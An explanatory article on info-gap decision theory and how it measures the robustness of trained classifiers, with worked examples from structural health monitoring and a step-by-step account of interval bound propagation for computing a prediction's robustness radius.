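# Info-gap decision theory and the reliability of machine learning models

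## What is an info-gap analysis, and why apply one to a trained model?

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options when the estimates behind the choice may be badly wrong and nobody can say how probable the errors are. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed it. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an "info-gap" as the disparity between what people know and what they would need to know to decide reliably. An info-gap analysis measures how large the error can get before a decision stops giving an acceptable result. Since 2006, engineers have applied this analysis to trained neural networks, beginning with networks that look for structural damage in vibration data.

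Info-gap theory grew out of the problem of measuring a small amount of toxic or radioactive material somewhere inside a block of other material. The block absorbs part of the radiation on its way to the detector, so the same amount can give a strong or weak signal depending on where it lies. Technion's *Assay of Material* explains that a probability distribution over the possible layouts would require either strong assumptions or a lot of data. In work from 1985, Ben-Haim looked for a way to place detectors without such a distribution. Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* describes how this work led through mechanical systems and mechanical reliability to a general theory of decisions, which Ben-Haim published in books in 2001 and 2006. Along the way, Ben-Haim (1999), in *Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty*, worked out axioms for the sets of possible errors that the theory uses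 in place of probabilities.

### A classifier that passes its test

Structural health monitoring uses sensors on a bridge, aircraft or machine to detect and classify damage. Suppose engineers fix accelerometers to a bridge and reduce each recording to a few numbers, called features. They then want a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "undamaged" or "cracked girder".

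A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network that can do this. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The last layer gives one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. For example, the digit-classifying network in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) has 64 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 units and 10 outputs, and it classifies 98% of its test images correctly.

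Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_m$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax doesn't change the ranking of the classes. Its formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a softmax value of 0.95 are correct 95% of the time, even though the outputs look like probabilities.

Engineers usually divide their labelled recordings into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the network, such as those with different numbers of units or lengths of training. They keep the test set back until the end, then use the network's accuracy on it to estimate its accuracy on new data. That estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test data resemble the new data.

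The resemblance is often poor on real structures. Zhang and Liang (2025) review 68 studies of vibration-based monitoring in *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* and give several reasons. Damage is rare, so most datasets consist largely of healthy states. Temperature, humidity, wind and traffic all change how a structure vibrates, and sensors drift or fail. Models trained under one set of conditions often do badly under another, a problem known as domain shift. These effects can also mask damage, whether sudden or caused by years of ageing, according to *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026).

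A careless split between training and test data can hide the problem until the system is in use. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) covers classifiers that diagnose bearing faults, and reports that 8 of 18 papers examined from 2025 split their data at random. A random split can put recordings of the same bearing in both the training and test sets, so a network can score well by recognising the bearing rather than the fault.

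A classifier may have a test accuracy of 95% when tested only on mild days with light traffic, but engineers also need to know how it will perform in a hard frost, with a heavy lorry on the bridge and one sensor drifting. A probabilistic answer requires a joint distribution over temperatures, loads and sensor faults, ideally for the bridge in its damaged state, for which data are rarely available. An info-gap analysis measures how far an input that the engineers already have can change before the classifier stops meeting their requirement, and it does not need the joint distribution.

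### The parts of the analysis

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, builds every analysis from a system model, a performance requirement and an info-gap model.

The system model is a function $R(q,u)$ that gives the outcome, or "reward", of a decision $q$ when the uncertain quantity takes the value $u$. Here $q$ could be the choice of network and $u$ the features that reach it. Anyone who holds a trained network's weights can compute its output for any given input exactly. This is an advantage over most of Ben-Haim's own examples, where the system model is an approximation, as the equations for a bridge are.

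The requirement is the worst performance that the user will accept, written $R(q,u) \ge r_c$.

The info-gap model is a family of sets $U(h,\tilde u)$ around the nominal value $\tilde u$, which is the best estimate of $u$. The number $h \ge 0$ is the horizon of uncertainty, and it fixes the size of the set. One simple family lets every feature be off by up to $h$:

$$U(h,\tilde u) = \{\,u : |u_i - \tilde u_i| \le h \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

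In any info-gap model, the set at $h=0$ contains only the nominal value (contraction), and a larger $h$ gives a set that includes all the smaller ones (nesting). Nobody knows $h$, and even with $h$ fixed, nobody knows which member of the set is the true one. The family has no largest set, so the analyst never has to name a worst case. According to Technion, the one exception is for quantities with limits built into their definition, such as a probability, which cannot exceed one.

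From these parts Ben-Haim defines the robustness of a decision:

$$\hat h(q,r_c) = \max\Big\{\,h : \min_{u\in U(h,\tilde u)} R(q,u) \ge r_c\Big\}$$

The robustness is the largest horizon $h$ at which the lowest reward anywhere in the set still meets the requirement. Because the sets are nested, a larger one contains every bad case from a smaller one. The lowest reward therefore cannot rise as $h$ grows, and a requirement that fails at one horizon fails at all larger ones. If it fails even at the nominal value, the robustness is zero by convention. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* would call the result by an older name, the radius of stability. Researchers still dispute whether such a radius is of much use when the estimate is poor.

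Errors can also help. The opportuneness function gives the smallest horizon at which a windfall, a reward $r_w$ well above the requirement, becomes possible:

$$\hat\beta(q,r_w) = \min\Big\{\,h : \max_{u\in U(h,\tilde u)} R(q,u) \ge r_w\Big\}$$

A large robustness is good, and so is a small $\hat\beta$, because it means that a slight error in the right direction would be enough. Robustness is a guarantee over the whole set, while opportuneness needs only one favourable member.

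### A worked example: the alarm score

For example, a hypothetical alarm combines two features into the score $2x_1 + x_2$ and sounds when the score reaches a threshold of 3. A recording from a damaged bridge has the nominal input $(1.5,\ 1)$, so its score is 4. The requirement is that the alarm sounds for this recording.

Let each feature be off by up to $h$. The worst case has both features too low by the full $h$, which takes $2h$ off the first term and $h$ off the second. The lowest possible score is therefore $4 - 3h$, and for a required score $r_c$ of at most 4 the robustness is

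$$\hat h = \frac{4 - r_c}{3}$$

With $r_c = 3$, this gives 1/3. As a check, subtracting 1/3 from both features gives about $(1.17,\ 0.67)$, where the score is exactly 3. The best-case score is $4 + 3h$. Suppose a score of 5.5 would be high enough to close the bridge without a second inspection. The opportuneness for that score is $1.5/3 = 0.5$.

The robustness of 1/3 depends on this choice of sets. If the analyst instead requires the squares of the two errors to add up to at most $h^2$, the largest fall in the score is $\sqrt5\,h$, and the robustness becomes $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, for the same alarm and recording. (Ben-Haim derives the general version of this formula for an investment portfolio, where the return is also a weighted sum of uncertain quantities.) Two robustness values are comparable only when they come from the same kind of set, with the features in the same units.

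If the operator raises the threshold to 3.4 to reduce false alarms, the robustness drops to 0.2, and at a threshold of 4 it is zero. In every info-gap analysis, the more the user demands, the less error the decision can tolerate. The most important point for Ben-Haim, which he calls "zeroing", is that estimated performance has no robustness. In this example, the alarm gives a score of 4 if the recording is exactly right, and any error in the wrong direction lowers the score.

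Ben-Haim's beam example illustrates this. A beam of length $L$ carries an estimated load of $\tilde\varphi$ per metre, the true load may differ from the estimate by up to $h$ at any point, and the beam fails if the bending moment exceeds a critical value $M_c$. In the worst case, the load is higher than estimated by $h$ everywhere. The largest moment is then $(\tilde\varphi + h)L^2/8$, at the middle of the beam, so the robustness is $8M_c/L^2 - \tilde\varphi$. A beam just strong enough for its estimated load has a robustness of zero. No competent engineer would build such a beam, but people often choose classifiers by their estimated accuracy.

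The parallel is not exact, because accuracy on a finite test set changes in steps, whereas an alarm score falls with even the smallest error. If every correctly classified recording is at least slightly away from the point where its class would change, a small enough error leaves the accuracy unchanged. The robustness of the estimated accuracy is then the smallest error that would change the class of any of those recordings, which is above zero but may be very small.

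### Choosing by best estimate or by tolerance

Suppose a second alarm ignores the second feature and uses the score $x_1 + 2$, on the same scale as the first alarm's score. It gives the damaged bridge 3.5, so the first alarm is better on the best estimate. But an error of $h$ can lower the second alarm's score by only $h$, compared with $3h$ for the first, so the second alarm's robustness is $3.5 - r_c$.

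| Required score | Robustness of $2x_1 + x_2$ | Robustness of $x_1 + 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

At a required score of 3, the second alarm tolerates 50% more error than the first, but at 3.4 the first tolerates more. Ben-Haim calls this preference reversal. It happens because the two robustness curves cross, here at a required score of 3.25.

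Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, compares two ways of choosing. The optimizer takes the option with the highest $R(q,\tilde u)$, the outcome on the best estimate. The robust satisficer takes the option with the highest robustness, $\hat h(q,r_c)$. "Satisfice", a term the theory takes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, means to aim for an outcome that is good enough. Ben-Haim (2026), in *Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory*, the outline of a two-session course, still has the user satisfice the outcome and maximize the robustness. A third rule, for people seeking a windfall, picks the option with the smallest $\hat\beta$.

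Ben-Haim (2024), in *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load*, argues that a better estimate is not a good reason to prefer a design, because the estimate has no robustness. That argument alone doesn't favour either alarm, since the second also has zero robustness at its own estimate of 3.5. The choice between them depends on how fast each score falls as the error grows and how much room the requirement leaves. If the operator needs 3.4, the optimizer's pick is also the more robust one. Ben-Haim accepts that the theory doesn't single out one rational decision, because the ranking depends on a requirement the user must supply.

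It also depends on whether the user has put everything that matters into the requirement. So far the alarms only have to sound when the bridge is damaged, and the most robust alarm under that requirement would be one that always sounds. Ben-Haim's example of monitoring a river for contamination treats missed detections and false detections as separate requirements, and the lecture notes suggest combining several requirements by taking the lowest robustness among them. We can add a recording from the undamaged bridge with features $(0.5,\ 0.4)$, for which the score must stay below 3. The first alarm gives this recording a score of 1.4 and tolerates errors up to about 0.53. The second gives it 2.5 and tolerates errors up to 0.5. Over both recordings the first alarm's robustness is still 0.33 and the second's is still 0.5, so the second is still more robust at this threshold.

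## How is the robustness of a classifier defined?

The comparison of the two alarms used the lowest robustness over two recordings, which requires both to be classified correctly. A test set may hold hundreds of recordings, and a trained classifier usually gets a few wrong even without added error. Requiring every recording to be classified correctly would therefore give it zero robustness. Engineers instead define a separate robustness for each prediction, or measure how much error a network can tolerate before its accuracy on the test set falls too low. Ben-Haim (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Learning*, uses another definition, which covers every measurement that a class could produce, recorded or not. These definitions can give very different robustness values for the same classifier.

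### One prediction

Write $C(x)$ for the class that the classifier gives to an input $x$, and $y$ for the true class of a recording whose nominal value is $\tilde x$. The robustness radius of that prediction is

$$\hat h(\tilde x) = \max\{\,h : C(x) = y \text{ for every } x \in U(h,\tilde x)\,\}$$

This is the general info-gap definition with a particular reward, namely the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The requirement is that the reward stays at or above zero. A recording that the classifier gets wrong at its nominal value has a radius of zero. (In the examples below, a reading that lands exactly on the boundary between two classes counts as correct.)

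For a correct prediction, the radius is the distance from the recording to the nearest decision boundary, where the class changes. The corresponding term in research on attacks against neural networks is "minimal adversarial perturbation", which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in guarantees, describes as the closest input at which the decision flips. Researchers in that field imagine an attacker who chooses the error, but the distance is the same if the error comes from a loose cable.

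"Robust" can also mean only that the prediction doesn't change. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier robust at an input if every input within a given distance gets the same class, and "astute" if that class is also the right one. A classifier can be robust in this sense at a recording deep inside the wrong region, though the recording's radius under the formula above is zero. The distinction matters once the system is in use, because nobody then knows the true class. An engineer can compute how far the input may move before the output changes, but not whether the output was right.

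### A test set

Harvey, Worden and Todd (2014), in *Robust evaluation of time series classification algorithms for structural health monitoring*, define the robustness of a whole classifier as the largest uncertainty level at which its worst-case accuracy still meets the required minimum. Each test recording has its own interval of possible errors, which becomes a box around the recording's nominal point in feature space. The recording counts as correctly classified only if the whole box lies inside the region of the correct class, because a box that crosses a decision boundary makes more than one class possible.

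Worden, Pierce and Manson (2006) use a similar count in *Robust Reliability of Neural Networks Using Information-Gap Models*. They count the recordings whose possible classes include the correct one, then subtract the number of recordings with more than one possible class.

For example, take five test recordings. The classifier gets one wrong, and the other four have radii of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08.

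| Horizon $h$ | Recordings still correct | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 4 | 80% |
| above 0.01, up to 0.03 | 3 | 60% |
| above 0.03, up to 0.05 | 2 | 40% |
| above 0.05, up to 0.08 | 1 | 20% |
| above 0.08 | 0 | 0% |

If the user requires 60%, the robustness is 0.03. If the user requires 80%, it is 0.01. The classifier fails a requirement of 100% at the nominal values, so its robustness is zero. In general, if the requirement is at least $k$ correct recordings, the robustness is the $k$-th largest radius. A requirement of 70% also gives 0.01, because meeting it takes four correct recordings out of five.

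Only one of the five radii determines the robustness at a given requirement. If the largest radius were 0.8 instead of 0.08, the robustness at a 60% requirement would still be 0.03, but the average radius would rise from 0.034 to 0.178. Some researchers do use an average. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) defines the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of features that must flip before the decision flips, and the robustness of a model as the average of that number over all possible inputs. Two networks with similar accuracies had model robustness of 11.77 and 3.62. That is a large difference in typical tolerance, but a user can't work out from an average how many predictions survive an error of a given size. In the five-recording example, only two predictions survive an error equal to the average radius.

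### Errors that all recordings share

The worst-case accuracy in the table assumes that each recording has the error that is worst for it, so one reading may be too high and the next too low. This assumption makes sense for random noise, but a sensor with a constant bias shifts every reading by the same amount in the same direction.

Let $c_i(\delta)$ be 1 if recording $i$ is still correct after an error $\delta$, and 0 if not. With $N$ recordings and all errors limited to size $h$,

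$$\frac1N\sum_i \min_{\delta_i} c_i(\delta_i) \;\le\; \min_{\delta}\frac1N\sum_i c_i(\delta)$$

The left side is the worst-case accuracy with independent errors, and the right side is the worst-case accuracy with one common error. The inequality holds because any recording misclassified under a common error is also misclassified under its own worst error. Robustness to a common error is therefore at least as large as ordinary test-set robustness.

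The five recordings can show how much larger the robustness is for a common bias than for independent errors. Suppose the classifier uses one feature and reports damage when the reading reaches 1. The undamaged recordings read 0.99 and 0.95. The damaged ones read 1.03, 1.08 and 0.90, and the classifier misses the last. The radii are the same as before. A sensor that reads too high can cause new mistakes only on the two undamaged recordings, and a sensor that reads too low can cause them only on the two damaged recordings the classifier had caught. With $h = 0.05$, independent errors can cause two new mistakes and leave 40% correct, while a common bias can cause only one and leave 60% correct. At a 60% requirement the robustness is 0.03 for independent errors and 0.05 for a common bias. At 80% it is 0.01 for both.

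When the required accuracy is 40%, the difference has no limit. With independent errors, $h$ can be at most 0.05, but no bias takes the accuracy below 40%. A very large bias makes the classifier report the same class every time, and that class is right for at least two of the five recordings. Someone who looked only at the robustness would think that this classifier could tolerate any bias.

The two definitions sometimes agree. If all five recordings came from a damaged bridge and read 1.01, 1.03, 1.05, 1.08 and 0.90, a sensor that read too low would spoil them in the order of their radii, just as independent errors do. The usual definition is therefore a safe choice for an engineer who worries about sensor bias, but it underestimates the robustness of some classifiers more than others, so it could rank them in the wrong order.

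Banerjee and Singh study errors shared by several inputs to larger networks in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024), and mention faulty input devices as a natural source of them. They point out that two inputs may each have an error that fools the network even though no single error fools both. A program that checks the inputs separately cannot prove that no single error fools both, because each check fails. Their program, RACoon, tracks how the computations for different inputs depend on each other.

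RACoon gives stronger guarantees than separate checks do. For one network that reads handwritten digits, with every pixel off by up to 0.13, separate checks prove an accuracy of at least 74.5% under a common error, and RACoon proves at least 89%. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the figures are 46% and 71%. The gap ranges from 6 to 25 percentage points across the 14 settings that Banerjee and Singh tried. These minimums are averages over random samples of 10 or 20 images, and the true accuracies may be higher. Some of the gap may come from RACoon's tighter calculations rather than from the difference between common and independent errors.

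Checking for a common error over a whole region of inputs is harder still. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves a result of this kind for backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make a network misbehave on inputs that contain them. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no manageable number of robustness checks on single inputs can determine whether a network has a backdoor. Searching a test set for a common error is easier because the set is finite, but the search still has to consider the recordings together.

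### Every measurement a class could produce

Test-set robustness covers only the surroundings of recordings that somebody has already made. Ben-Haim starts from the classes instead. Each class $n$ has its own nominal measurement $\tilde u_n$ and its own info-gap model $U_n(h,\tilde u_n)$, which contains the measurements that the class could produce at horizon $h$. The robustness of a classifier $C$ is

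$$\hat h(C,r_c) = \max\{\,h : \|C(u)-n\| \le r_c \text{ for every } u\in U_n(h,\tilde u_n) \text{ and every } n\,\}$$

Here $\|C(u)-n\|$ measures how different the reported class is from the true one, so the analyst can treat some mistakes as worse than others. Setting $r_c = 0$ allows no mistakes.

Suppose a reading is nominally 1 for an undamaged beam and 3 for a cracked one, and either reading can be off by up to $h$. A classifier that reports a crack for readings above 1.6 has an error-free robustness of 0.6, because the undamaged beam's reading can reach the threshold when $h$ reaches 0.6. A threshold of 2 gives a robustness of 1. Any threshold between 1 and 3 classifies both nominal readings correctly.

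No threshold does better than 2. At a horizon above 1, the two intervals overlap, and a reading in the overlap could come from either beam. Any classifier must give that reading one class, and the answer will be wrong for the other beam. Ben-Haim calls the horizon at which overlap begins the asymptotic robustness:

$$\hat h_\infty = \max\{\,h : U_n(h,\tilde u_n)\cap U_m(h,\tilde u_m)=\varnothing \text{ for all } m\neq n\,\}$$

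This limit depends only on the class models, so it applies to a threshold, a neural network or a human expert. If a classifier's error-free robustness is far below the limit, a better classifier could help, but if it is close, only better class models can raise it much. In practice, that may mean measuring something else.

A simple rule reaches the limit. The gap function

$$\Gamma_n(u) = \min\{\,h : u\in U_n(h,\tilde u_n)\,\}$$

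measures how far the set for class $n$ must grow before it contains the measurement $u$. The rule assigns $u$ to the class with the smallest gap. For the beams the gaps are $|u-1|$ and $|u-3|$. A reading of 1.7 has gaps of 0.7 and 1.3, so the rule reports no crack, whereas the threshold of 1.6 would report one.

Suppose no two class sets overlap at horizon $h$, and let $u$ be any measurement that class $n$ could produce at that horizon. The set for class $n$ contains $u$, so $\Gamma_n(u)\le h$. No other class's set contains $u$ at this horizon, so every other gap is larger than $h$. Class $n$ therefore has the smallest gap, and the rule picks it. This holds for every class and every such measurement, so the rule makes no mistakes until the sets overlap.

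The result depends heavily on the class models. Suppose readings from the cracked beam can be off by $2h$ instead of $h$. The limit drops to 2/3, and the best threshold moves to about 1.67. The threshold of 2 now has a robustness of only 0.5, while the threshold of 1.6 still has 0.6, so the ranking of the two classifiers reverses.

The proof also applies only when the classifier is allowed no mistakes. With three grades of damage, numbered 1 to 3, nominal readings of 1, 3 and 5, and equal intervals, the smallest-gap rule has an error-free robustness of 1. If the user accepts mistakes of one grade, its robustness rises to 3. But a classifier that always answers "grade 2" is never wrong by more than one grade, so its robustness is unlimited. The alarm that always sounds has the same problem, and the solution is again to add conditions to the requirement.

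### The overlap limit in image data

Yang and colleagues found the same limit in machine learning by treating a class as the set of all its genuine inputs, rather than using a single nominal value. They prove that if inputs from different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, the rule that picks the nearest class is right for every error up to $r$. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that, as with the beam thresholds, when the classes are exactly $2r$ apart, many straight boundaries can have perfect accuracy but only one has the greatest possible robustness.

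Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so the limit is about 0.37. Researchers usually test robustness on these images with errors of up to 0.1. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the closest such pair is 0.212 apart, so the limit is about 0.11, and researchers usually test with errors of up to 0.031.

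Overlap between classes is therefore a poor explanation for a network's failure on those tests. However, the measurements come from finite samples, and more images could reveal a smaller distance between the classes. The proof also shows only that an accurate and robust classifier exists. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, existing training methods did not find one that was both as accurate and as robust as the theory allows.

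If all classes share a single horizon, the closest pair limits it. For example, if three classes have nominal readings of 1, 3 and 10, the limit is 1 because of the first pair, even though the class at 10 could tolerate far more. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes this problem for a fixed radius, where a large radius makes the regions around nearby classes intersect and a small one leaves isolated points less robust than they could be. Using a separate radius for each prediction avoids this.

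### Revising the class models

Since no rule beats the smallest-gap rule on error-free robustness, Ben-Haim turns to improving the class models. He uses measurements whose true class is known. If one of them has a smaller gap to the wrong class than to its true class, and is not extraordinary, it is evidence against at least one of the two class models. The analyst can then change the list of classes, the form of the sets or just their parameters.

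His example changes the parameters. Hallux valgus is a deformity of the big toe that can put too much pressure on the joint at its base. Ben-Haim compares the pressures under the joints of the big toe and the little toe, $u_1$ and $u_2$, scaled relative to average body weight. The nominal values are $(1,\ 1)$ for a healthy foot and $(1.3,\ 0.8)$ for an affected one. The healthy class has circular sets and the affected class has elliptical ones, which gives the gap functions

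$$\Gamma_1(u)=\sqrt{(u_1-1)^2+(u_2-1)^2}$$

$$\Gamma_2(u)=\sqrt{w_1(u_1-1.3)^2+w_2(u_2-0.8)^2}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the shape of the ellipse. Ben-Haim fixes $w_2 = 1/w_1$, which keeps the ellipse's area constant at any given $h$. Without a constraint like this, the analyst could shrink both weights until every measurement looked like an affected foot.

He has six measurements, all from affected feet. For each value of $w_1$ he computes an "empirical robustness", the largest $\Gamma_2$ among the measurements that the smallest-gap rule classifies correctly. (His general definition also requires the rule to classify every measurement with a smaller gap correctly.) As $w_1$ rises from zero, the rule at first classifies three of the six correctly, and the empirical robustness falls as the ellipse adapts to those three. It jumps up when the rule classifies a fourth measurement correctly,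 falls again to a local minimum at $w_1 = 0.38$, and then rises as the fit gets worse.

Ben-Haim chooses the local minimum, where the fitted ellipse is about 2.6 times as long in the direction of big-toe pressure as in the other direction. He rejects the global minimum and doesn't look for a maximum, because empirical robustness can be large for opposite reasons. The class model may describe the variation so well that the rule classifies even extreme measurements correctly, as with the jump at the fourth measurement. Or the model may be so poor that its sets must expand a long way to include ordinary measurements, as with the rise after 0.38.

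Ordinary robustness doesn't have this problem, because the analyst compares classifiers under one fixed uncertainty model. Here the uncertainty model changes, and so does the scale on which $h$ is measured. For example, a measurement of $(1.6,\ 0.8)$ has a gap to the affected class of about 0.18 when $w_1 = 0.38$ and 0.30 when $w_1 = 1$, though the foot is the same. Ben-Haim accepts that his test breaks down here, because deciding whether a measurement is extraordinary requires an uncertainty model, and that model is what is in doubt, so the analyst has to look at why the gap changed.

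The example illustrates the procedure but is weak evidence that it works. At the chosen weight, the rule still misclassifies two of the six measurements, so the revised models pass Ben-Haim's test only if those two are extraordinary. None of the six measurements came from healthy feet, so the fit also can't show how many healthy people the new ellipse would misdiagnose.

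## How is the robustness radius of a neural network computed?

The robustness radius of a prediction depends on every input in a box around the recording. The box holds infinitely many inputs, so nobody can run them all through the network individually. Interval propagation instead calculates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network, covering the whole box in one calculation. Worden and colleagues used it with INTLAB, an interval-arithmetic toolbox for MATLAB. The radius it gives is never larger than the true one, but it can be much smaller, depending on the network.

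### Interval propagation, step by step

The calculation starts from a chosen horizon $h$, which gives each feature the interval from $\tilde x_i - h$ to $\tilde x_i + h$.

The weighted sum in a first-layer unit is lowest when every feature with a positive weight is at its lower end and every feature with a negative weight is at its upper end. If feature $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, and unit $j$ adds the constant $c_j$, the bounds on the sum are

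$$\underline s_j = c_j + \sum_{w_{ji}\ge 0} w_{ji}\,l_i + \sum_{w_{ji}<0} w_{ji}\,u_i$$

$$\overline s_j = c_j + \sum_{w_{ji}\ge 0} w_{ji}\,u_i + \sum_{w_{ji}<0} w_{ji}\,l_i$$

For example, if $x_1$ lies in $[1,2]$ and $x_2$ in $[0,1]$, then $2x_1 - 3x_2$ lies between $2-3=-1$ and $4-0=4$.

The unit then applies its activation function $\sigma$, commonly tanh or $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neither function decreases as its input rises, so the output lies between $\sigma(\underline s_j)$ and $\sigma(\overline s_j)$.

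These intervals are the inputs to the next layer, and the same two operations repeat until the last layer gives an interval for each class's score. The prediction passes at horizon $h$ if the lower bound for the correct class is at least as high as the upper bound for every other class.

A pass is a proof because, at every step, the new interval contains every value the quantity could take, so the final intervals contain every score the network could produce from the box. Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, call an interval calculation with this property an inclusion function. Computers round their results, so a strict proof also requires the software to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

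A larger $h$ widens every interval, so a prediction that fails at one horizon fails at all larger ones. The analyst can therefore find the largest passing horizon by bisection, starting with one horizon that passes and one that fails, then repeatedly testing the midpoint and substituting it for the end that had the same result. Twenty rounds shrink the gap to about a millionth of its original width. The analyst should report the lower end, because only that end comes with a proof. An interval pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network, so finding one radius takes about as much as 40 evaluations. Repeating the search for every test recording gives the radii needed to calculate the robustness of the whole classifier.

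### Softmax bounds

An analyst who wants bounds on the softmax values has to take more care, because the score $z_k$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of $p_k$. Dividing one interval by the other sets $z_k$ to its lower end in one place and its upper end in the other, which no single input can do. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{z_k}$ first leaves

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne k} e^{z_j - z_k}}$$

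This rises with the class's own score and falls with every other score. If $z_j$ lies in $[l_j,u_j]$, the best possible bounds from these intervals are

$$\underline p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{e^{l_k}+\sum_{j\ne k}e^{u_j}}, \qquad \overline p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{e^{u_k}+\sum_{j\ne k}e^{l_j}}$$

Suppose two classes have scores in $[1,2]$ and $[0,0.5]$. Direct division puts the softmax value of the higher-scoring class between 0.30 and 1.99, although softmax values cannot exceed one. The formulas above give bounds of 0.62 and 0.88.

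Worden and colleagues find the class whose softmax interval has the highest upper end, use the lower end of that interval as a threshold, and count every class whose interval reaches the threshold as possible. This rule is safe, but with three or more classes it can find an overlap when the score intervals have none. For example, if the correct class scores between 2 and 3 and two others score between 0 and 1.9, the correct class always wins. But its softmax value can fall to 0.36 and another class's can rise to 0.44, because the two bounds use different scores for the third class. Whenever the softmax intervals are separate, the score intervals are too, so comparing scores never gives a smaller radius and sometimes gives a larger one.

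### The dependency problem

An example network has two inputs and two hidden units, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. It outputs class A if $a - b$ is at least zero and class B otherwise. The nominal input is $(1,\ 0.4)$, which gives $a = 1.4$ and $b = 0.6$, and its correct class is A.

While both units are active, $a-b = (x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2) = 2x_2$, so $x_1$ cancels out. The class changes when $x_2$ falls below zero, which takes an error of more than 0.4. The true radius is 0.4. (At horizons above 0.3, some inputs in the box switch $b$ off, but then $a-b$ equals $a$, which is still positive.)

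Interval propagation gives $a$ a lower bound of $1.4-2h$ and $b$ an upper bound of $0.6+2h$. The lower bound on $a-b$ is therefore $0.8-4h$, which reaches zero at $h = 0.2$. At that horizon $a$ can be as low as 1.0 and $b$ as high as 1.0, but not for the same input, because the lowest $a$ requires $x_1 = 0.8$ and the highest $b$ requires $x_1 = 1.2$. Replacing $a$ and $b$ with intervals discards the fact that both depend on $x_1$.

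Interval arithmetic takes little computation but usually produces very conservative bounds. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) attributes this to the dependency problem, in which quantities that share inputs are treated as if they were independent. Each layer of a deep network combines such quantities, so the bounds can become looser from layer to layer.

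An easy way to remove part of the excess is to subtract the formulas for two classes' scores before inserting the bounds. If the scores are $3a$ and $2a$ with $a$ between 1 and 2, their intervals $[3,6]$ and $[2,4]$ overlap, but their difference is $a$, which is at least 1. This works for any network whose last layer is a weighted sum, but it doesn't help with $a-b$ above, where the shared input is further back in the network.

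A network that computes the score $2x_2$ directly has the same decision boundary near this input as the two-unit network, and the same true radius of 0.4. Its interval bound is $2(0.4-h)$, so interval propagation proves the full radius. A third network, with the score $2(x_2-0.1)$, has a true radius of 0.3, and interval propagation proves all of it. The third network therefore has a larger interval radius than the two-unit network (0.3 versus 0.2), even though its true radius is smaller (0.3 versus 0.4).

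A ranking of networks by interval radius can reflect how their weights are arranged as well as what the networks do. Training also affects the ranking. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but training a network against its own interval bounds can make them tight. A network trained this way may have a larger interval radius than an ordinary one partly because its bounds are tighter.

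Better tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Relusplitter that makes a network harder to analyse without changing its outputs. It rewrites the network so that ReLU units that stayed on, or stayed off, across the whole input region no longer do. The network's true radius is unchanged, but a verification tool may need longer to prove it or may run out of time.

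### Splitting the input region

The overestimate shrinks as the input box gets smaller. An analyst can therefore cut the box into pieces, run interval propagation on each, and accept the horizon if every piece passes. In the two-unit example only $x_1$ needs cutting. With its range in $k$ equal slices, the provable radius is

$$\frac{0.4\,k}{k+1}$$

One slice gives 0.2, three give 0.3 and ten give about 0.36. No finite number gives the full 0.4.

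The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of 10 inputs into three makes 59,049 boxes. Practical programs use a strategy called branch and bound, which cuts only the boxes that are still undecided, but the computation still grows steeply as inputs are added. Adam and Likas, who used such a search to map out which inputs lead to a given class, describe the amount of computation as intolerable at around 10 inputs. They were exploring the entire input space, though, and a small box around one recording may need far fewer cuts.

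### Linear bounds

Another remedy is to keep formulas instead of numbers. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs and inserts the input ranges only at the end. In the two-unit example, this keeps $a = x_1+x_2$ and $b = x_1-x_2$, so $x_1$ cancels out. The drawback is that every bound now has a coefficient for each input.

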